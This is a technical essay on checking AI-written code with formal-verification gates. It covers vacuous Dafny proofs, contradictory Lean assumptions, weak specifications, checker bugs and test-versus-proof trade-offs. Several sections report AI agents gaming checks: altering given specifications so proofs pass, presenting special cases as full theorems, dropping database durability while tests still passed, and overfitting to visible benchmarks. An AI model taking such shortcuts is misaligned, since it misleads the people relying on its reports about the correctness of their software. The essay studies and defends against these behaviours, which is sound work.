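Dafny accepts a method that has no postcondition. It still proves that the method terminates and stays within its arrays, but there is no claim about the result to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens when a model writes the code. They distinguish three levels:

1. Dafny accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one postcondition, which Dafny marks with the keyword "ensures".
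3. At least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

The third level is their binding rule. If a method has postconditions E₁ to Eₙ and the specification file is S, the rule accepts the method when

n ≥ 1, and some Eᵢ mentions a predicate or function that S defines

A script can check this in under 10 milliseconds, because it only reads the code and proves nothing.

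Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of 1,447 Python problems ten times. The model wrote its solutions in Dafny, using a prompt that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that satisfy the binding rule | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

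On HumanEval, only about 31 of 1,625 accepted programs had a proof tied to a defined specification. The prompt probably explains much of this, since its example is a method without a postcondition, followed by expected results that Dafny assumes instead of proving. The code was mostly good, with 92.6% of attempts passing the basic tests, but Dafny's acceptance was almost no evidence that a program gave the right answers.

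Vempaty and colleagues stress that failing the rule does not prove that a specification is empty. For a function that doubles a number, "the result equals 2x" is a complete postcondition, but the rule rejects it because it mentions nothing from the specification file. The rule also accepts a postcondition that uses a predicate from that file, even if the predicate is always true. It therefore suits a gate that keeps its specification in a separate, frozen file. Such a gate does little harm by rejecting a good postcondition, because the model can rewrite it to use the frozen predicate.

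The example of finding the maximum of a list shows what the binding rule catches and what it misses. In the first version, the specification file contains a correct predicate called MaxCorrect, but the method has no postcondition. Dafny accepts the method, but the binding rule rejects it. In the second version, the method has MaxCorrect as its postcondition, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] now passes both checks. Post2Exe, a test from another benchmark, can expose this fault by trying the postcondition on right and wrong outputs, much as VerusEval does. Here it would show that MaxCorrect accepts 0 as well as 7.

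Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, enforces the binding rule. They added the rule after finding that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted in an early version violated it. They then tested VCG on two sets of Rust problems, counting only programs in which every component had a Dafny proof and satisfied the rule. Hidden tests still failed for 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) in one set and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) in the other. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or mistakes in the tests rather than from faulty specifications. Passing the tests did not mean that a specification was good, either. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed, only 535 also passed a stricter series of checks that included Post2Exe.

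### Assumptions that contradict each other

SP1's theorem for SLTI, an instruction that compares a register with a constant, had an extra assumption because of a copying mistake. One assumption required an entry in SP1's table to be 0, and another required the same entry to be 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem without any gap in the proof. Once someone corrected the mistake, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 had handled SLTI correctly all along. Until then, an edit could have broken SLTI without breaking its proof.

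Models make this kind of mistake too. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench*, by Cornish and colleagues, in which a model had to express in Lean the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

If a proof still succeeds after someone deliberately breaks the code it is about, the proof may be vacuous. A more direct check keeps the assumptions, replaces the conclusion with "false", and tries to prove the result. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this check to detect three of four deliberately vacuous statements. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses the same check in Dafny but warns that a failed attempt does not show that the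 assumptions are consistent, because the solver may have missed the contradiction.

A gate can get firmer evidence by requiring a concrete input that satisfies every assumption. For the withdrawal function in the previous section, a balance of 50 and an amount of 20 would work. The input should be typical, because assumptions can be consistent and still exclude nearly every input that users will supply.

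### Specifications that allow or require wrong answers

IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, processed each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. According to Silva and colleagues, Fonseca and colleagues used a small patch to switch off the code that detects repeated requests, and the program still verified. A gate with that specification would have accepted the patch, which could let the system process a repeated payment request twice.

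DafnyCert looks for such weaknesses automatically. It calls a specification strong if every permitted input has exactly one acceptable output, and weak if some input has more than one. To show that a specification is weak, it finds a second program that also verifies and an input for which the two programs return different outputs. One benchmark problem asks how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large, but the postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. The original program returns 462 when the ladder's only rung is at height 463 and the maximum step is 1.

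To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert has Dafny prove that no two different outputs are acceptable:

for every permitted x and all y and z: Post(x, y) and Post(x, z) implies y = z

Of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 were weak. Among single-method files in the larger benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Language models had assigned the labels, and Silva and colleagues found that each label reflected the pipeline step that produced the specification rather than its quality. Industrial specifications may be better.

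A weak specification, meaning one that allows several outputs for the same input, isn't always faulty, since compressors and model checkers have many acceptable outputs. A specification that allows only one output can still be wrong. For example, "the result is the smallest element" allows exactly one answer for every nonempty list, but it is wrong for a function that should return the maximum.

SP1's wrong theorems had this second problem. LH loads two bytes from memory and LW loads four, but the theorems for both described loading one byte. Finishing their incomplete proofs would have proved the wrong behavior. Alex Hicks found these theorems and the contradictory one for SLTI by having a language model list every theorem with its assumptions and compare each with the RISC-V specification. This audit is easy to repeat whenever the theorems change, although the model may miss a mistake or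 object to a correct theorem.

Succinct later reported similar mistakes in VEIL, a different project that adds privacy to cryptographic proof systems (Dalal, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*). Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the definitions and theorem statements as well as the proofs, and they repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists". This swap is easy to overlook, but "every lock has a key that opens it" does not mean the same as "one key opens every lock". The models also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, so the theorems ruled out fewer attacks than intended.

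Dalal never caught Claude taking shortcuts. Even where a mistake had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version from the paper along the way. Because the errors weren't attempts to cheat, safeguards against cheating would not have caught them. Succinct noticed most of the problems only after building a page that showed each Lean statement beside its English version. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the model. The project was still worthwhile because it showed that one protocol's privacy guarantee was slightly weaker than the paper claimed.

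### Statements altered along with the code

Even a correct specification is useful only if the model proves it unchanged. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), changing the given specification was the most common shortcut among models writing Verus proofs, and smaller models were especially prone to it. The project's checker hashes each function's specification before and after the model's work and rejects the proof if the hashes differ. *QED* (2026) describes subtler changes in mathematical proofs, such as proving a special case and presenting it as the full theorem.

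A gate that only compares the text of a theorem statement can miss a change in its meaning, which also depends on definitions elsewhere. Suppose the theorem is "every accepted transfer is valid". An edit to the definition of "valid" can make the theorem easier to prove while leaving its text unchanged.

Lean's *Comparator* deals with this by comparing everything the statement uses. The user writes a trusted challenge file that contains the theorem without its proof, and the model supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then works as follows:

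1. It builds both files in a sandbox, an environment that limits what their code can do.
2. It exports the results and checks that every definition the theorem uses is the same in both.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the solution through Lean's kernel again, and through a second kernel if the user wants one.

Anthropic used a comparator on Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, so nobody had to search the proof for a changed definition.

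Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file is right. A participant in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive warns that generating challenge files from untrusted AI output is an easy trap, because everything else depends on them. The challenge should also leave no definitions for the model to fill in. Otherwise a person has to check them, because the model may be able to supply one that makes the theorem trivial.

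Compiling the solution before running Comparator is also unsafe, because Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, and the solution could alter the challenge. Not every comparison tool protects against this sort of attack. AXLE's *verify proof* matches statements in a similar way, but its documentation recommends also using isolated tools for untrusted code.

### ProofPatch and reviews that expire

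Comparator checks one proof against one statement. When a program changes every day, someone also has to know which earlier reviews are still valid. Che and colleagues built ProofPatch to track this. When a reviewer accepts or rejects a Lean theorem, the tool stores a receipt with the decision and a fingerprint of what the reviewer saw.

The fingerprint R(d) of a theorem or definition d is a hash of its own content and the fingerprints of everything its statement depends on within the project:

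R(d) = H(F(d), all pairs (u, R(u)) where d depends on u)

Here H is the hash function, and F(d) is the fingerprint of the statement itself after Lean expands its notation. For a definition, F(d) also covers the body. A change to any definition therefore changes the fingerprint of every theorem that relies on it, directly or indirectly. The fingerprint excludes proofs because the kernel checks them.

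A reviewer can also lock parts of the project, and the gate rejects any edit that violates a lock:

| Lock | Edits it blocks |
|---|---|
| Statement | Changes to what a theorem states |
| Definition | Changes to the body of a definition, as well as its type |
| Trust | New dependence on an axiom outside the permitted list |
| Environment | Changes to the version of Lean or its libraries, or to imported project files |

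Che and colleagues give the example of a function that moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. An edit changes its definition from max(lo, min(hi, x)) to min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two versions agree whenever lo ≤ hi, and every proof in the file still passes. But for lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the original gives 5 and the new version gives 0. The gate blocks the edit because the reviewer had locked the definition. It also sends back six of the seven earlier reviews, three of them for theorems that never mention the function by name. Here the reviewer can confirm all six decisions, since those theorems only concern ranges where lo ≤ hi.

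People would soon get annoyed and ignore a tool that sent back too many reviews. Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, with 12,898 artificial reviews, and it sent back 118 of them. A simple comparison of the theorems' text missed 78 of these 118 and sent back 54 others needlessly. In one case, an edit changed a setting above a definition, so Lean interpreted the definition differently even though its text stayed the same. This affected 26 theorems.

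In 344 runs with Qwen3.5-122B, ProofPatch never accepted a file with a missing proof or a changed locked statement. Some tasks asked the model to prove locked statements, most of which were false. The model often declined, and it submitted a file with either fault only 13 times. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and the model is much less capable than the best current ones.

ProofPatch also helps reviewers judge a statement before they lock it, by searching for counterexamples and checking whether each assumption is necessary. Its warnings were right 88 to 96% of the time, but they flagged only 5 to 8% of the statements that misrepresented their English versions. Most of the statements it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

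### Unproved assumptions and axioms

SP1's six incomplete load theorems depended on lemmas whose proofs ended in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The check marks in Lean's editor don't reveal such a gap in an earlier lemma. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every unproved statement that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound, are harmless. A gate should reject a proof that depends on any other axiom unless someone has approved that axiom.

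The SP1 project declared four axioms of its own. Two state that a RISC-V memory check always succeeds. This is true for SP1, but the project had to assume it because Lean could not process the loop in the check. Another states that an optional memory-protection feature is off. The proofs don't cover SP1 with that feature on, because the constraints then no longer force every instruction to come from the loaded program.

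An axiom list can also expose a more unusual problem, in which compiled code disagrees with Lean's logical definition of a function. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of Lean that seemed to prove the theorem using an option that runs compiled code and trusts its result. When one string function was used to get a single byte at an enormous position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole original string. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The editor showed the usual check marks, but the axiom list had an extra entry for the compiled result. Lean's developers have since fixed the function.

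`#print axioms` does not list assumptions written into the theorem itself. SP1's theorem for JALR contained one. JALR jumps to an address that it computes by adding a constant to a register and then setting the last bit to 0. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 left out the last step and required the unmodified sum to be divisible by 4, so its prover crashed on 1,001. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, which excluded the sums that crashed the prover. A comment in the code described the assumption as unproved.

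A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the JALR fault. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, and the other failure involved an instruction it had never supported. Gunton points out that the fault was outside the scope of the Lean project, which set out to show only that SP1 never accepts a wrong step, not that it can handle every valid one. The fault can still crash a user's program. For each assumption in a theorem, a gate should therefore record a proof, a run-time test, or the name of a person who has accepted the risk.

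Dafny and Verus need a similar search, because both let programmers assume a statement without proof. Dafny also lets them skip verification of a whole method. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), scripts check for added assumptions and changes to the specification before any proof can enter the main branch. A language model also reviews the proof, but its approval can't override a failed check.

### Faults in the checker

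Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect Comparator.

The second was more serious because it worked even against Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. It became known when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the proof exploited two unrelated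 bugs, one in each checker. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, so the latest version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

A false proof of this kind may show no outward sign unless its conclusion is absurd, and conclusions about software usually look reasonable. The best check is a second kernel that different people wrote from scratch. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a third bug, in which several versions of the official kernel accepted an invalid definition, while kernels that built the relevant data themselves rejected it. A second kernel gives less protection if it copies code from the first. The checker lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had ported that part of the code from the official kernel.

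Using two checkers helps only if both are up to date. When a team learns of a soundness bug, it should also recheck the edits it has already accepted, which requires keeping their proofs.

Dafny's users also have to trust its solver, which has a history of bugs, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) notes. Certificates like those that Philipp's agents added to z3 reduce this risk for the queries they support.

### Differences between the model and the machine

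lean-zip, the verified compression library, was the subject of an unusually good test in April 2026. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author removed the proofs and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. In 105 million runs on generated inputs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two faults outside the proofs.

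One fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. The other fault was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file could be marked as containing several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory.

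*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with verified code, nine of them in parts without proofs. One, a mismatch in byte order between backends, caused decryption failures in Signal. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* states that not all of libcrux, one of the two libraries, is verified, but users who see only the library's name can easily miss this. A gate should therefore report which functions its proofs cover and treat an edit to any other function as unproved.

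A gate can accept a bad edit when the proof is about a separate model of the program, because that model may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment in which Claude had to model how the database Etcd implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Raft, which passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

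Running the model and the program on the same inputs can expose many differences but, like certified test runs, covers only the inputs someone tries. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator to a language model because correcting one of the translator's rules fixes every later translation. Proofs about machine code still depend on a model of the processor and operating system, and they may not cover every program that uses a library. The proofs in *Pre-QED* (2026) cover only the calls that one test program makes, so a program that uses the library differently gets no guarantee.

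### Deploying a different build

The SP1 proofs use constraints extracted from SP1's source code, but the project did not record which version they came from. After Gunton and colleagues reported the JALR fault, Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0. Gunton's team did not try to update the proofs, so users of that version can't easily tell which theorems still apply. Gunton recommends re-extracting the constraints and rebuilding the proofs after every relevant change, and also recording the version of the RISC-V specification.

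A gate can accept a bad edit even when every check works. Two edits may each pass against the same champion but fail when combined, for example if one removes a test that the other relies on, so the gate must check the merged program. It should then store hashes of the source code, specification, libraries, compiler and finished program, and the deployment script should refuse any program whose hash doesn't match.

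If the proof is about source code, a matching hash does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly. Building the same source on two separate machines and comparing the results can expose tampering on one of them, but not a compiler bug that affects both.

Hashes also don't detect changes in how people run the program. Turning on SP1's memory protection would leave the code unchanged but break an assumption of its proofs. The simplified midpoint function is correct only if no array has more than about a billion elements. The deployment script should check such settings and limits wherever it can.

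### An ordered checklist

The first four steps are about the specification, so a team needs to repeat them only when the specification or its assumptions change.

| Step | When | What to do | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before freezing the specification | Read each formal statement beside its English version | They differ, or an important requirement is missing |
| 2 | Before freezing the specification | List every assumption and who or what ensures it | An assumption has no proof, test or owner |
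| 3 | Before freezing the specification | Supply an ordinary input that satisfies all the assumptions, and try to prove "false" from them | No such input exists, or the proof succeeds |
| 4 | Before freezing the specification | Try right and wrong outputs, and a deliberately broken program | The specification rejects a right output, or accepts a wrong output or the broken program |
| 5 | For every edit | Compare the specification and all the definitions it uses with the protected copy | Anything has changed without approval |
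| 6 | For every edit | Check that the code's postconditions refer to the frozen specification | A required postcondition is missing |
| 7 | For every edit | List axioms, missing proofs and skipped checks, including those in dependencies | Any item is not on the permitted list |
| 8 | For every edit | Check the proof again in a clean environment, with a second checker if one exists | Either checker rejects the proof or gives no result |
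| 9 | Before deployment | Compare the model with the real program, and test the unverified code around it | Their outputs differ, or a test fails |
| 10 | Before deployment | Compare the program's hash and settings with the gate's record | Anything does not match |

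## What the gate adds to tests and review, and what it cannot replace

A gate justifies the extra checking only if it stops faults that tests and code review miss. Anthropic compared proofs with random testing in its October 2026 work on formal verification. Claude had written a Rust interpreter for part of Python, which according to OpenNET came with a Verus proof that it follows CPython's semantics. The researchers reportedly planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five, and the proofs caught all seven.

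Verus has to reject any version that breaks its specification, so the seven rejections mainly show that the specification was detailed enough to cover these bugs. Seven planted bugs are also a small sample. Even if the sample was fair, a specification that caught only 65% of such bugs would catch all seven about one time in twenty.

The team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. Even that many tests would have about an 18% chance of missing a bug that affects one program in a million. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of the programs, which leaves about 850 disagreements that OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The proof did not prevent them, presumably because the formal description of Python simplified those cases or left them out. As Andrews and Zhang point out, Python has no precise written definition, and in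 practice CPython's behavior defines the language. A proof needs a written definition, and checking that definition against CPython requires running CPython.

### Faults that pass the tests

A coding agent reportedly made a database about six times faster by no longer storing data durably, and the database still passed its tests. Mukherjee (2026), in *Every fast write moves work somewhere else*, explains where such a speedup comes from. The fastest way for a database to handle a write is to copy the data into memory and report success immediately, but the data is lost if the power fails a moment later. For a durable write, the database waits until the data is on a disk before reporting success, which takes much longer.

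An ordinary test writes a value, reads it back and compares the two. It passes in both versions because the value is still in memory. To find the fault, a test has to cut the power just after a successful write, restart the machine and look for the data. Stopping only the database program may not be enough, since the operating system can still save data that the program has already passed to it.

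A formal gate would also have accepted the edit if its specification described only the answers to queries. To reject the edit, the gate would have needed a specification that every confirmed write survives a crash, and a machine model that distinguishes memory from disk. IC3-Evolve's gate rejected the edit that seemed to solve nine more circuits because the gate's specification happened to cover what that edit broke.

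Patches that pass the tests but are still wrong seem to be common. On the *SWE-Proof* benchmark, about one in four passing patches is wrong. At that rate, a team that merges 40 passing patches a week adds about ten faults, though many may never matter because nobody will supply the input that triggers them.

Storm and Shamim (2026) give a much more reassuring figure from the database company Cockroach Labs in *Five months treating bugs like patients*. Their pipeline of coding agents requires a reviewed plan before any code is written, strict tests, and several stages of review before a merge. Over five months, it processed more than a million lines of code with only seven reverts. But a team reverts an edit only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the edit is the best response, so we can't infer from the seven reverts how many faults remain.

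Some faults have no effect until the program grows. *Claude's Hidden Bugs* describes an experiment in which Claude built an order-processing system in four stages, ending with 15 subsystems. In the first round, the code passed its tests but contained two latent bugs, including a mismatch in shipping keys. The experiment was small and is mainly useful as an illustration.

The agent often writes both the code and its tests. In *PDD Kit*, Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) observe that such tests tend to pass for the code the agent wrote, even though the team may have meant something different. If the agent applies a discount before tax and the shop wanted it applied after, the tests will repeat the mistake and pass. A proof against a specification written by the same agent has the same weakness. Lavaee and colleagues call this "vibe verification" and consider it worse than no check, because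 it looks like assurance.

### What running the program can show

A test runs the real program, including parts that a proof leaves out, such as the compiler. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines what compiler faults mean for systems like SP1, which prove that a program ran correctly. If the compiler mistranslates the program, SP1 can correctly prove that the wrong program ran.

Establishing that a compiler fault matters takes considerable care. In the paper, an agent started from known faults in LLVM and searched for valid Rust programs that trigger them. A fault counted only if such a program returned an incorrect result under ordinary compilation. The agent also had to check the expected outputs outside the compiled program, a sensible precaution for any test because a faulty compiler could also break the assertion meant to expose the fault.

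Tests don't need a complete specification either. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a project and infers general properties its code should have. Property-based testing then looks for violations on many generated inputs. For example, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once. A function can satisfy this property without sorting correctly, but a violation is still a bug. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages, and the developers have fixed several. People had to check the results by hand because an inferred property can be wrong.

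Random testing is weakest on rare inputs, because the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to a fault's rarity. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* proposes a method that borrows from formal verification and uses the program's structure to divide up the testing problem. The computing it needs grows with the logarithm of the fault's rarity, so making a fault ten times rarer would add a fixed amount of work instead of multiplying it by ten. If the method works well outside the published demonstration, it would considerably narrow the gap between tests and proofs.

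Testing is hardest to replace for claims about speed, where a proof can give false confidence. GenDB-V, a Cornell project, has agents write database engines and then formally verifies them. For engines that each handle one type of query, it reported average speedups of 22 to 61 times over two leading databases, DuckDB and Umbra. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) summarises an analysis by Umbra's creator, Thomas Neumann. On a machine he tested, Umbra answered all 22 queries of the TPC-H benchmark in about 540 milliseconds, and just moving the necessary data through memory takes about 280 milliseconds. An engine that reads the same data can therefore be at most about twice as fast as Umbra.

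Most of the reported gain came from preparing data for each query in advance. The generated code also used the way TPC-H's data generator numbers rows to calculate where a matching row is instead of searching for it. The code checks that this numbering applies, so its answers are correct on every database, but it is fast only on data numbered the same way. The benchmark figure would therefore mislead someone with different data, even though the proof is valid. GenDB-V's general-purpose engine, which handles any query in the part of the language it supports, was 1.27 to 3.4 times faster on TPC-H.

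Held-out benchmarks help keep an agent from overfitting to the benchmarks it can see, and sometimes just telling the agent that they exist is enough. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, had an agent work for a month on a program that searches text for patterns. The agent fitted the program heavily to a public set of benchmarks. After Luu warned it that a held-out benchmark existed, it made its optimisations general enough to do tolerably well on that benchmark too.

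Tests can also show that a specification is wrong or incomplete. Published test cases did this for FrodoKEM, and hidden tests probably did it for some of the programs that Vempaty and colleagues' system had verified.

### Faults without a written rule

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A tool can look for memory errors in any program, but it can't detect a double vote unless someone has given it the voting rule, and often nobody has written that rule down.

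Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about faults of this sort. A logic bug breaks an implicit rule of the program, usually without a crash or any other sign that automated tools recognise. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, both on known historical cases and in a search for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best. Faisal (2026) names the best two in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*. In code review, the model looks for flaws in the source code. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the program is right and investigates every point where the argument fails.

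If the withdrawal function is missing its guard, a model that tries to explain why the balance never becomes negative would get stuck at the subtraction. The model has to work out what the function is for, but nobody has to write a formula.

When Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads freed memory, which the compiler should never allow in safe code. The fault was more than seven years old. Claude also found over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which is itself a gate that checks small programs before the Linux kernel runs them, much as Necula's checker did for packet filters. Some of the flaws may only make the verifier reject safe programs, but even a widely used checker can have many faults.

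These results are a good reason to have a model review code even where no formal gate exists. A flaw in Orchard, the cryptocurrency Zcash's protocol for private payments, went undetected through four years of testing and audit. According to Axiom, a company that offers formal verification, one of Anthropic's models found it when a security researcher directed a targeted review.

Still, no checker verifies an informal argument, so a model that finds no fault may be wrong. category.xyz reports that formal verification of its blockchain software found bugs that leading models had missed in its trials. Combining informal argument with formal verification may work better than either alone. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software library in Lean, and that a couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes. The library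 may still contain mistakes, but writing down precisely what code does is evidently a good way to find them.

Someone also has to confirm the bugs a model reports. By late May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside reviewers had examined only 1,900. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 90.8% of those reviewed were real. The reviewed candidates were probably not a random selection, so the rate for the rest could be much lower. Tests and formal gates have a practical advantage over model review because a counterexample that replays on the real program needs far less human judgement than a written bug report.

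Older methods such as fuzzing also remain useful. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, a system based on language models found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This method of counting tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60%. On either estimate, each tool finds many vulnerabilities that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both.

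### Comparing the checks by type of fault

The entries for tests assume a good test suite and those for the gate assume a specification proof. Both are rough judgements.

| Fault | Tests | Formal gate | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer on a rare input | Usually miss it unless someone thinks of the input | Rejects it if the specification covers that answer | Often misses it, as with the midpoint overflow |
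| Memory error | Fuzzing finds many, but some remain for years | Rules it out in the code that the proof covers | Easily misses it in a large change |
| Misunderstood requirement | Miss it if the tests contain the same misunderstanding | Accepts it if the specification contains the same misunderstanding | Has the best chance, if the reviewer knows what users need |
| Slowdown | Benchmarks measure it for the workloads they include | Misses it unless the specification limits the number of steps | May notice a slow method but can't measure its effect |
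| Fault in an unmodelled dependency | Can find it if they run the real dependency | Misses it | Rarely extends to the dependency's code |

Unmodelled dependencies can include more than libraries. OpenNET notes that Anthropic's proofs don't cover problems with concurrent threads, code loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware. A test on one machine may also miss these problems.

Human review looks weak in most rows, but the other checks can be pointless if a requirement is misunderstood. People should therefore spend their time on what the program is supposed to do. *PDD Kit*, a prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research, organises the work this way. A planning tool asks the team questions about a proposed feature and records the answers, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens". Two people must approve the record. The parts that can be stated formally become a Verus specification,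 and tests check the rest. If the proof attempt reveals a contradiction in the specification, the question goes back to the team.

Approving a plan seems a better use of reviewers' time than skimming ten thousand lines of generated code. But Lavaee and colleagues label their picture of the time saved as illustrative, and approving a plan also takes concentration, because people can skim a plan as easily as code. Someone still has to check qualities that proofs and tests don't measure well, such as whether the next person will understand the code.

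### An order for the checks

Cheap tests should come first because they reject many edits at little cost. Suppose a model proposes 100 edits. The tests take two minutes per edit and reject 60, while a proof attempt takes an hour and would reject 70. Thirty edits would pass both. Running the tests first takes

100 × 2 + 40 × 60 = 2,600 minutes

or about 43 hours. Starting with the proofs takes

100 × 60 + 30 × 2 = 6,060 minutes

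or 101 hours, and accepts the same 30 edits. More generally, a team can divide the cost of each check by the share of edits it rejects and run the check with the lowest result first. SATLUTION's checks start with very easy formulas for the same reason.

The formal gate comes next, and it doesn't have to be slow or elaborate. *Kani* (Zech, 2026) describes a verifier for Rust that checks for memory errors and crashes without annotations. The programmer writes a harness, a short piece of code that calls a function with arbitrary inputs, and Kani looks for an input that causes a failure. By default it follows loops only up to a limit, but contracts that state what functions and loops do can remove the limit. In case studies on industrial projects, such contracts raised the guarantee from the absence of crashes to functional correctness and uncovered six previously unknown bugs. The campaign to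 verify Rust's standard library runs more than 16,000 harnesses for every code change, so it is already practical to check ongoing edits formally.

Edits that pass the gate then go through held-out tests, which should include real hardware, unusual workloads and faults such as a loss of power. Because these edits already have a valid proof, a failed test means that either the specification allows the wrong behaviour or the fault lies outside the proof's model. The details should go to the person responsible for the specification and not to the language model, so that the tests stay held out.

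A person then decides whether to change the specification. The same person handles edits that failed the gate because they add a feature the specification doesn't allow. If the specification changes, the edit restarts the whole process, because the old proof was of a different statement. Edits that leave the specification alone don't need this step, though a person should still review any code the proofs don't cover.

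The last step is a staged release, in which the new version first handles a small share of requests. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, a full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day. A release to 1% of requests would cause about ten, which is enough for monitoring to detect and far less trouble for users.

Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) shows how soon real use can expose a fault. Coding agents wrote a new storage engine in a weekend, and the team copied 24 million rows three times. The team switched the production system over at 01:44, and the first error appeared at 01:46. Switching back can be difficult because the new database may already contain data that the old one lacks, so a team should plan how to do it before the switch.

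Monitoring can't replace the earlier checks, because some faults produce no error message. The database that stopped storing data durably might have run for months without an error, then lost data at the first power cut.

### When a gate costs more than it saves

A simple estimate can show whether a gate is worth building. Let N be the number of edits in a year and q the share of edits with a fault that would pass tests and review but fail the gate. Each such fault costs L on average. The gate costs S to set up, mostly for the specification and the first proof, and c for each edit, including proof repairs and useful edits that it wrongly rejects. It pays for itself within a year if

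N × (q × L − c) > S

In a hypothetical internal reporting tool with 500 edits a year, 1% of the edits contain a fault the gate would stop, and each fault costs $1,000 to find and repair. An engineer needs ten weeks to set up the gate, which costs $40,000 at $4,000 a week, and checking each edit costs another $10. The expected saving per edit is also $10 (1% of $1,000), so the gate never recovers its setup cost.

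If the same program calculated customers' payments and each fault cost $50,000, the expected saving would rise to $500 per edit, or $490 after the cost of checking. The gate would recover its setup cost after 82 edits, in about two months. With the other figures unchanged, the gate breaks even after one year if a fault costs $9,000. If proof repairs raise the cost per edit from $10 to $100, the break-even fault cost doubles to $18,000.

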